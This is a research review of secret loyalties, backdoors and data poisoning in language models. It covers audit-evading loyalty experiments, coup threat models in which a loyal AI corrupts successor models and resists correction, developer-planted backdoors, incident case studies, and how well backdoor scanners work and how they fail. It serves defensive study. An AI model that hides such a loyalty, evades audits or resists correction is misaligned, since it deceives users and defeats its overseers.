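*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two ways in which a model's secret loyalty can vary. The model may act on the loyalty only after a fixed trigger, or it may look for opportunities in every conversation. It may also have one action to perform, or choose whatever would help most. A loyalty with a fixed trigger and a fixed action is an ordinary backdoor. The most dangerous loyalties would have neither. Their value to an attacker is growing because military staff now use AI models on classified networks and AI models help to build their own successors.

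The best experimental evidence concerns a narrower kind of secret loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained open-weight chatbots of three sizes to favour one politician by encouraging extreme acts, but only with users who already held extreme views. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met these conditions. When the user didn't hold such views or the politician was different, it appeared at most 2.5% of the time.

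Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by questioning them in five ways. They found nothing when the questions didn't name the politician, even if the auditor knew what kind of user would activate the loyalty. When the auditor did know the name, asking directly revealed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of each model's 30 answers. They call this low, but an auditor can ask more than once. The loyalty was harder to find in three further models whose training data contained less poison. Across all five methods, two of these revealed it once in 150 attempts and the third never did.

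Checking the training data worked better. Another model rated 100 examples from each dataset for signs of trouble. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, it gave seven examples its highest rating, and five of them were poisoned. It probably missed more than half the poison in the sample, but finding one poisoned example would be enough to start an investigation. This check wouldn't help against poison designed to look harmless.

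The experiment is good evidence that a model can hide a narrow loyalty from auditors who don't know whom to ask about, but weak evidence about models that decide for themselves when and how to act. The models in the experiment only had to recognise one kind of conversation, and even that took about 60,000 training examples, compared with fewer than 900 for a simple backdoor.

The ICML paper's example from a real product is Grok 4. In July 2025, users found that the model looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, the case doesn't meet the research agenda's definition, which requires that somebody caused the loyalty on purpose. But it shows that a commercial model can give one person's opinions special weight without its developer announcing it.

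#### What would have to be true

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee sets out three conditions for a catastrophe. The attacker must be able to train the loyalty they want, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must be capable enough and well enough placed to act on it. Banerjee thinks attackers can already meet the first condition, or nearly can, and is least sure whether a model can hide the loyalty. Companies can read much of a model's written reasoning and control every channel it uses, which counterintelligence officers cannot do with human spies.

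Banerjee thinks the third condition would be met once AI can automate AI research. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* explains that a loyal model doing that research could tamper with the training of later models so that they shared its loyalty. The attacker would have to succeed only once, and could wait until the models were powerful enough to be worth using. Banerjee most fears that a company's leaders or a state would use such models to stage a coup.

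If all three conditions hold, this attack is much worse than any other described here. But it is also harder to carry out than it sounds in the summary. A loyalty planted before training ends has to survive the rest of training, so Banerjee expects the attacker to also train the model to resist correction. The attacker would also want a test to prove that the loyalty had taken hold, and the company might be able to use the same test to detect it.

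A defender has one advantage over someone looking for a random trigger, because the list of people a model is likely to be loyal to is short. Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority candidates. Giving each one the 150 attempts that Lamerton and Roger used would require 3,750 answers, which takes little compute. However, those attempts barely worked on the models with less poison, and a more capable model might recognise them as a test.

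Banerjee also suggests having models from different companies check each other's work, since one attacker is unlikely to have corrupted them all. But he thinks one company will more likely than not get well ahead of the others, leaving no comparable model to check its work. Another suggestion is to monitor what staff ask a company's AI researchers to do. That could catch an engineer, but perhaps not a chief executive with the authority to switch the monitoring off. An insider could also corrupt the monitor. The research agenda cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a classifier that screens for dangerous requests.

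### When the developer is the attacker

A developer can backdoor its own model without poisoning anyone else's data or getting past anyone's security. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can often override controls and give a business reason for unusual access. They cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud as an example of what companies do when nobody holds their leaders to account. The fraud is also a close technical precedent, because the cars' software detected when they were being tested and reduced emissions only then.

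A hosted model gives a dishonest developer the most freedom. The developer can change it overnight, or send one customer's questions to a different version, and an auditor might never see what that customer saw. Rescorla considers local models somewhat safer, though they could still be malicious if an untrusted company trained them. Downloaded weights stay the same, so anyone can test them for as long as they like, and a backdoor would remain in them as evidence. But nobody can yet tell from the weights what their developer intended.

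A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up some control over the model but may gain reach through the models others derive from it. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on Hugging Face. However, derived models can lose some of the original's behaviour. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a DeepSeek model denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model trained to imitate it acknowledged the evidence. A backdoor with a rare trigger might also fail to pass to an imitator, unless the trigger appeared in the examples it was trained on.

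The DeepSeek answer is slanted, but anyone can discover the slant by asking the question. A developer that wanted to deceive foreign customers would presumably choose a less famous subject.

### What official assessments have found

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, has studied several Chinese open-weight models. It evaluated DeepSeek's in 2025, and CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* and Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* report the main figures. In July 2026, CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* and, with UK AISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. It also tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Kimi K3's developer.

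| Model | Finding | Evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | The most secure version was 12 times as likely as US models to follow malicious instructions in simulations | Weak security |
| DeepSeek | It answered 94% of malicious requests in jailbreak tests, against 8% for US models | Weak safeguards |
| DeepSeek | It repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as US models | Bias |
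| Kimi K2 Thinking | It was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic | Bias |
| GLM-5.2 | No publicly known hijacking attack worked, but it never refused to develop software exploits | Good security by one measure, weak safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks | Weak safeguards |

None of these findings is evidence of a planted backdoor. Anyone who can send such an email can exploit a model that follows malicious instructions in emails, including criminals who attack Chinese companies. A saboteur would normally want a weakness that only they could use. The tests of GLM-5.2 covered its abilities, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but didn't look for hidden triggers.

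CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that Z.ai's hosted service might behave differently. Its results therefore apply to the downloadable weights, but not necessarily to the hosted service.

These assessments come from a government with a stake in the result. NIST published the DeepSeek evaluation with a statement from the commerce secretary that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements may still be sound, but summaries that combine different risks can mislead. CNAS (2026), in an article that favours tougher action against Chinese developers, says CAISI's reports found serious security vulnerabilities and "deep ideological alignment" with the Communist Party, but neither finding shows that anybody planted a trigger.

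In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that Chinese models' behaviour could differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. That is correct, as the calculation about rare triggers shows, but it applies to American models too. The committees compare the models to equipment from Huawei, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion replacing, and argue that AI models are harder to trace once companies rename and adapt them. Their report has a classified annex, so the public can't judge all their evidence.

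Another official warning is about copying rather than backdoors. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that three US agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting huge amounts of text from American models to train their own.

#### The Qwen3-Coder test

The result closest to a planted backdoor comes from a company. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write a hackable app when the customer was an American defence contractor than when it was a Chinese one. When the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group, the chance that any user could read other people's private data was 28% higher.

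Luria works for Hirundo, which sells modified models and says its version of Qwen3-Coder closed these gaps. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no independent replication and no reply from the Qwen team by 1 November.

The effect is smaller than the one CrowdStrike measured in DeepSeek-R1, where mentioning Tibet made vulnerable code 43% more likely. Hirundo closed the gaps by removing the model's political alignment, which suggests they were a side effect of that training. A separate backdoor would have been more likely to survive the removal. Customers would be worse off whether the gaps were a side effect or a backdoor, but only an attacker who knew about the effect could plan to exploit it.

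### What spies can already do

States can get into important computers without compromising a model. In August 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners warned that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were keeping long-term access to critical infrastructure networks around the world. A year later the NSA (2026) joined a warning about another Chinese-linked group, which had built its own systems for attacking military and infrastructure networks. Banerjee and Aarne note that the Triton malware targeted industrial control systems directly.

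Breaking into a network directly gives an attacker more control than planting a backdoor in a model. Hackers inside a network can look around, change their plans and leave when they have what they want. A backdoor does only what its designer planned for, unless it gives the attacker access to the network. However, it could reach thousands of organisations through one model, whereas hackers have to work on each network separately.

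An insider who can replace the weights on an AI company's servers may also be able to steal those weights or read customers' conversations. A state that wants to know what foreign officials are thinking could get answers immediately by reading their conversations, without altering the model. Sabotage would make more sense if the state wanted to cause mistakes rather than learn secrets.

Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, argues that poisoning also lets a state prepare an attack well in advance, by leaving a manipulation dormant until a crisis. But companies replace their models often. If there were a 5% chance of a suitable crisis each year and the target changed its model annually, the attacker would have a 95% chance of losing each backdoor before using it, and would then have to compromise the next model. A drone or a power-station controller might run the same model for ten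 years, during which the chance of a crisis would be about 40%. The attacker would still have to get a backdoor into that system, and its owner would have ten years to find it.

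## What has been seen outside the laboratory, and what would go unseen?

Nobody has publicly documented an attack in which a criminal or spy changed a model's weights, got the behaviour they wanted and caused harm that somebody measured. Many events resemble such an attack in one or two respects, and journalists and compilers of incident lists often call them poisoning. Four questions help to separate them.

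| Incident | Did the learned weights change? | Was it deliberate? | Did the intended behaviour appear? | Did anybody record harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False "not spam" votes | Probably, when filters retrained | Yes | Providers published no figures | No |
| Tay, 2016 | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes: abusive posts, and Microsoft withdrew the product |
| Odd ransomware files on VirusTotal | Unknown | Probably | Unclear | No |
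| Sabotage by data labellers (survey reply, 2022) | Apparently | Yes | Apparently: the models got worse | No figures |
| PoisonGPT, 2023 | Yes | Yes, by researchers | Yes | No |
| Nightshade | Unknown | Yes, by artists | No known case in a commercial generator | No |
| Pravda network | Unknown | Probably | Sometimes, perhaps only through web search | No |
| Grok 4's unlocking tag, 2025 | Possibly | Apparently not | Reportedly, but by accident | No |
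| DeepSeek-R1 and Tibet, 2025 | Yes, in the developer's own training | No evidence of it | No known intention | No |
| Apollo-9 wristband, March 2026 | Almost certainly not | Yes | Yes | No, because it wasn't for sale |
| Fake OpenAI repository, May 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Nobody has counted the victims |
| Miasma worm, June 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes: stolen keys, over 100 organisations affected |

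No row has a firm yes in every column. Miasma did the best-documented damage but didn't change a model's weights. PoisonGPT certainly changed a model's weights, but it was made to demonstrate a risk and hurt nobody. Tay would have four firm answers if Microsoft had explained how Tay learned.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company wanted it to pick up how people aged 18 to 24 talk, but some users sent it racist and inflammatory messages, and Tay was soon posting Holocaust denial. According to Hershkovitz, it tweeted more than 96,000 times within 16 hours of its launch. Microsoft shut it down and apologised.

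Microsoft blamed the change in Tay's behavior on a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, but never disclosed what the vulnerability was. The attack was data poisoning if Tay adjusted its weights in response to messages, but closer to retrieval poisoning if it only stored recent messages and reused them in its replies. In the second case, deleting the stored messages would have fixed the problem. The speed of the change doesn't show which happened, because a system that retrains continuously could also go wrong within hours.

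Tay had no hidden trigger. Microsoft found out quickly because anyone on Twitter could see what had happened. A backdoor's designer would try to avoid such quick discovery.

### Nightshade

Artists can use Nightshade to poison their pictures before posting them. The tool makes small changes that people barely notice but that mislead a model in training. For example, a picture that anyone would recognise as a dog can have features the model associates with cats. If a developer trains an image generator on enough of these pictures captioned "dog", the generator may start to draw cats when users ask for dogs.

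Shawn Shan and colleagues, who built Nightshade, call this "prompt-specific" poisoning because it damages the model's response to particular words. Only a small share of training pictures show any one subject, so the artists need far fewer poisoned pictures to damage how the model draws that subject than to damage the whole model.

Hershkovitz lists artists who use Nightshade among those who poison data, but doesn't identify any commercial generator that they have damaged. A developer could avoid the problem by using pictures it collected before the tool existed. A developer whose model was damaged would have little reason to announce it, so silence from the companies isn't strong evidence that Nightshade has failed. Many artists only want AI companies to leave their work alone, so they get what they want if a company skips their pictures for fear of poison, even though no model is damaged.

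### The fake OpenAI repository

In May 2026 somebody used a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter release to spread malware that steals passwords. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the attack worked. The attacker copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to run a setup script. The script printed fake training output to look normal, then fetched further instructions from a public website, so the attacker could change the malware without altering the repository. On Windows machines, the last step installed a program that collected browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots.

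The repository became the top trending one on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked computer-generated. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* repeats both the download figure and the warning, though the warning could easily be left out of a headline. Even a real download could only have harmed someone who then ran the script on Windows.

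HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories that another account had uploaded in April. The repositories had names like those of popular open-weight models, and one was labelled "uncensored".

The malicious instructions were in code that came with the model, so the attack did not require a compromised model. A victim who ran the script with OpenAI's genuine weights would still have lost their passwords. Microsoft treats this kind of tampering as ordinary malware.

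Malware scanners search for harmful code, so they have a fair chance of catching a password-stealing script that comes with an ordinary model. A scan for backdoors would miss the script, because nothing is wrong with the model's weights.

In this case, the attacker faked a copy's popularity to put it at the top of a list that many people use to choose models. Somebody could promote a backdoored model in the same way, which weakens the objection that nobody would notice a stranger's model among the thousands on offer. This attacker, however, wanted passwords, which ordinary password-stealing malware could send the same day.

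### How an event becomes an incident

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news reports. One entry, *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China*, describes a "covert industry chain" that supposedly puts false data and backdoors into large models. An AI system wrote the summary and the reasons for classing it as an incident. The classification is based on a news article about attacks that had caused or were causing harm. The entry names no model, attacker or victim, and includes no measurement of the harm.

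This is a reasonable way to track what the press is worried about. But the number of entries is an unreliable estimate of the number of attacks, because it counts a well-publicised scandal several times and misses any attack that no journalist heard about. The OECD warns readers not to treat the information as its official view.

Expert reports can have the same problem. Hershkovitz, writing for INSS, an Israeli security institute, presents four prominent "real-world" cases of data poisoning. Two are real events, Tay and the Pravda network, but it's unclear whether either changed a model's weights. The other two are research demonstrations.

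Carlini and colleagues, who studied poisoning through Wikipedia edits and lapsed domains, found that about $60 would buy control of 0.01% of a dataset. In another study, researchers poisoned a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner that can kill at the wrong dose. The poison changed the predicted doses for three-quarters of the patients in the data by an average of 93%, but no patient took any of those doses. Hershkovitz describes the warfarin study as a research demonstration when presenting the case, then calls data poisoning "an operational threat executed by a diverse ecosystem of actors".

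#### "Poisoning-as-a-service"

Hershkovitz also writes that criminal groups now offer "data poisoning-as-a-service", renting out access to compromised datasets and models. If this is true, criminals could buy attacks they lack the skill to carry out. But he names no sellers or customers and gives no prices.

His footnote for the claim lists six works: three academic publications about attack methods, a company's blog post, a web article about the supposed business model, and a post on GovLoop, a website for government employees. The GovLoop post contains predictions for 2025, and its writer is an executive at Rubrik, which sells data-security products (Seals, 2025, *Rubrik Unveils 2025 Government Cybersecurity Trends*). A market for poisoning may exist, but most of these sources are not of a kind that could show that it does.

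Another of his claims has a similar problem. He writes that investigators have traced several recent poisoning incidents in public model repositories and AI "middleware" to contractors who work for states. The works he cites include *BadNets*, the stop-sign paper from 2017, and a laboratory study of attacks on database software.

### What practitioners say

Companies may know about attacks that never reach the press, so researchers have asked them. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed staff at 28 organisations and asked which attack on machine learning would affect them most. Ten chose poisoning, more than any other attack, and four chose backdoored models. (The answers add up to 29, although each organisation could pick only one.)

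The answers to this question reflect what organisations feared rather than what they had experienced. One financial company was worried about an attack like the one on Microsoft's chatbot Tay four years earlier. A security analyst at another organisation thought attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" compared with phishing and malware. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models, so many of them might not have noticed an attack.

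*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. About 17% said they had seen somebody get round an AI system, but the researchers classified only five of the descriptions as attacks on machine learning, three of them evasion. Many of the other descriptions were too vague to classify or concerned data breaches and ordinary hacking.

Two replies, or 1.4% of the sample, described poisoning. One mentioned only systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". The other described employees of a partner company who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation and were stalling or sabotaging the work, "harming the models".

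The labellers' sabotage is one of the most believable cases in the table, even though it rests on one anonymous reply. The labellers had access to the data and an obvious motive. They needed no technical skill, and they had no use for a trigger because they wanted the models to perform badly. A company would probably treat such sabotage as a staffing problem and never report it.

Other replies show that people can easily mistake an accident for an attack. One respondent described something like poisoning in a malware detector, then explained that the cause was a badly configured filter. Grosse and colleagues also invented a threat, training data that deletes the model, to check whether people were answering carefully. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern about it.

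The researchers recruited the 139 people through their own contacts and online communities, so the sample wasn't random. Even if it had been, the true share who had seen poisoning could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%. Fewer than a third of respondents said they knew about attacks on machine learning. The survey also took place before companies commonly gave language models broad access to their computers, so it provides little evidence about agents.

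### What a clean record proves

Suppose attackers have used *k* backdoored models, and the public has the same independent chance *q* of learning about each one. The chance that nobody has heard of any is

(1 − q)ᵏ.

With 20 attacks and a 5% chance of learning about each, this is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A clean record would be unsurprising even though 20 attacks had happened. Other values give very different answers:

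| Chance of learning about each attack | None known after 5 attacks | None known after 20 | None known after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 33% | 1.2% | Practically zero |

The chance of hearing about none of *k* attacks falls below 5% once *k* reaches roughly 3/*q*, which is about 60 attacks if *q* is 5% and about 300 if *q* is 1%. So the lack of a confirmed case is decent evidence that backdoor attacks are less common than phishing, which people report in huge numbers. But we can't tell from it whether there have been no attacks or a dozen.

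Someone's opinion should therefore change less than they might expect. Imagine a person who starts out thinking that zero attacks and 20 attacks are equally likely. With *q* at 5%, a clean record should lower their probability for 20 attacks from 50% to

0.36 / (1 + 0.36) ≈ 26%.

If *q* were 50%, the same record would lower it to about one in a million. The argument depends almost entirely on *q*.

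The formula also assumes that discoveries are independent, which is probably wrong. If 20 attackers used the same method, a researcher who learned to recognise it might expose all of them in a week. In the extreme case, where the public learns about either all 20 or none, a 5% chance of discovery leaves a 95% chance that no attack is publicly known.

Another problem is that *q* must vary greatly between attacks. It was close to 100% for Tay. An agent that deletes a customer's files will also attract attention, though investigators may blame prompt injection or a stolen password and never test the model. A coding model that writes slightly more flaws for one customer may never be noticed. An absence of known incidents is therefore strong evidence against conspicuous attacks but almost no evidence against subtle ones.

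For an attack that does no obvious damage, *q* is a product of three probabilities:

q = P(somebody examines the model) × P(the examination finds the backdoor) × P(the finder makes it public).

Detection research can tell us about the middle one.

### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) describes a scanner that searches a model's weights for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data. The Microsoft team found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned data especially well.

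The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model tends to write out memorized training examples. The scanner collects 510 outputs using different settings, then picks out recurring pieces of text because the trigger is likely to be among them.

Next, the scanner places each candidate before ordinary questions and measures three things. The first is attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input most influence the next word. In a backdoored model, attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger is weak, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The other two are how random the model's output is and how much it differs from the normal answer. A working trigger makes the output less random and very different from normal. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and checks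 whether any of them makes the model repeat a fixed response or at least doubles the rate at which it writes vulnerable code.

A defender looking for a backdoor may not need to recover the exact trigger, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model they tested, one token from the trigger worked about half the time. But an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

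The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code, or 87% overall. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

These are good results on a fairly easy test. The researchers made 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves, and nearly all the backdoors were of one simple kind. They also tried two earlier detection methods on their models, and both did worse than their inventors had reported. This scanner could also do worse when other people test it.

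The false-alarm result is encouraging, but 13 models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass 13 tests without a mistake about 5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). Even a much lower error rate would produce many false alarms on a large repository. Suppose 10 of the roughly 9,000 Hugging Face models whose refusals have been removed had backdoors, and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones. It would find about nine backdoors and raise about 90 false alarms. Analysts could probably handle that many, because the scanner also gives them a suspected trigger to test.

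Microsoft acknowledges several other limits. The scanner needs the weights, so customers can't use it on a hosted model. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss backdoors of other kinds. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), other researchers tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a harder backdoor. They built a model whose hidden behaviour depended on an obsessive interest in Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. When the model wrote 512 short pieces of text without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that wouldn't have activated it. They didn't run the full scanner, but it can't recognise a trigger that the model never writes down.

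### The ToxScreen benchmark

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, with roughly 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model.

The simplest method tested about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, on each model. It attached each candidate to about 150 test prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

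That makes the method look better than it would be in practice, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list. For a single-token trigger, a real defender could instead try every token in the model's vocabulary, but searching for longer triggers quickly becomes impractical. With 24,000 tokens and 150 prompts, testing every token takes 3.6 million trials, and testing every ordered pair takes about 86 billion.

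Some settings also produced too many false leads. In one model, 97% of the random tokens made it label harmful requests as safe, so the real trigger did not stand out. In another, the real trigger ranked 345th. Planting a backdoor often made the models easier to jailbreak in general, and it changed their scores on a truthfulness test by up to 10 percentage points. A defender might therefore notice that something was wrong without finding the trigger. Hughes and colleagues regard this as useful, and it may be enough for a company deciding whether to install a model.

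More sophisticated searches did worse. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that two methods for automatically constructing a trigger never found the planted one and kept finding ordinary jailbreaks instead. A third method, which measured how much each token changed the model's reliance on the weights responsible for refusals, found the planted trigger 42% of the time.

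The backdoor that would worry a defender most made the model write negatively about a named person when that person came up. It worked at every model size, between 55% and 100% of the time. Searching for odd tokens can't find it, because it used no special word. As with the narrow secret loyalties, the defender would first have to suspect the right person.

#### Does the defender need to know what to look for?

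Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants, because ordinary models are full of behaviours that work like backdoors. For example, if a user writes "Respond Spanish:" before a question, the model switches to Spanish. A scanner that flagged every phrase with a large effect on the output would flag that phrase too.

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner to work without knowledge of the attacker's aim, and it can suggest triggers that way. But to decide whether a model has a backdoor, it checks for either a repeated response or more vulnerable code. Someone would have to think of a different check to catch a model that leaked passwords or flattered a politician.

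Researchers keep finding ways around methods that look for suspicious text. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues) describes backdoors that respond to the position of text in the input rather than its content, so there is no trigger phrase to recover. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that some poisoning also survives filtering of the training data, based on tests of 11 such defences.

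### A rough figure for the chance of discovery

For a simple backdoor in an open-weight model, the detection step might succeed about 87% of the time, going by Microsoft's results. Nobody knows how many downloaded models anyone scans. If it were 5%, and nine finders in ten published what they found, then

q = 0.05 × 0.87 × 0.9 ≈ 4%,

and the chance of a clean record after 20 attacks would be about 45%. Improving the scanner from 87% to 100% would barely change this. Scanning ten times as many models would raise *q* to about 39%, and 20 attacks would then be almost certain to leave some trace in public.

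More scanning would help much less with backdoors that respond to a topic, a person or a situation. If current methods found only one in ten of them, *q* would be at most 10% even if someone scanned every model on Hugging Face and published every discovery. Outsiders can't examine the weights of a hosted model, so finding and disclosing a backdoor is up to the company, which may prefer to fix it quietly.

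Victims could discover some attacks without a scanner by tracing the damage back to the model, but only if they had kept the model. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the fake OpenAI script to wipe the whole machine, and Hugging Face removed the repository. Those were the right responses to a password stealer, but they would have deleted much of the evidence if the weights had also contained a backdoor.
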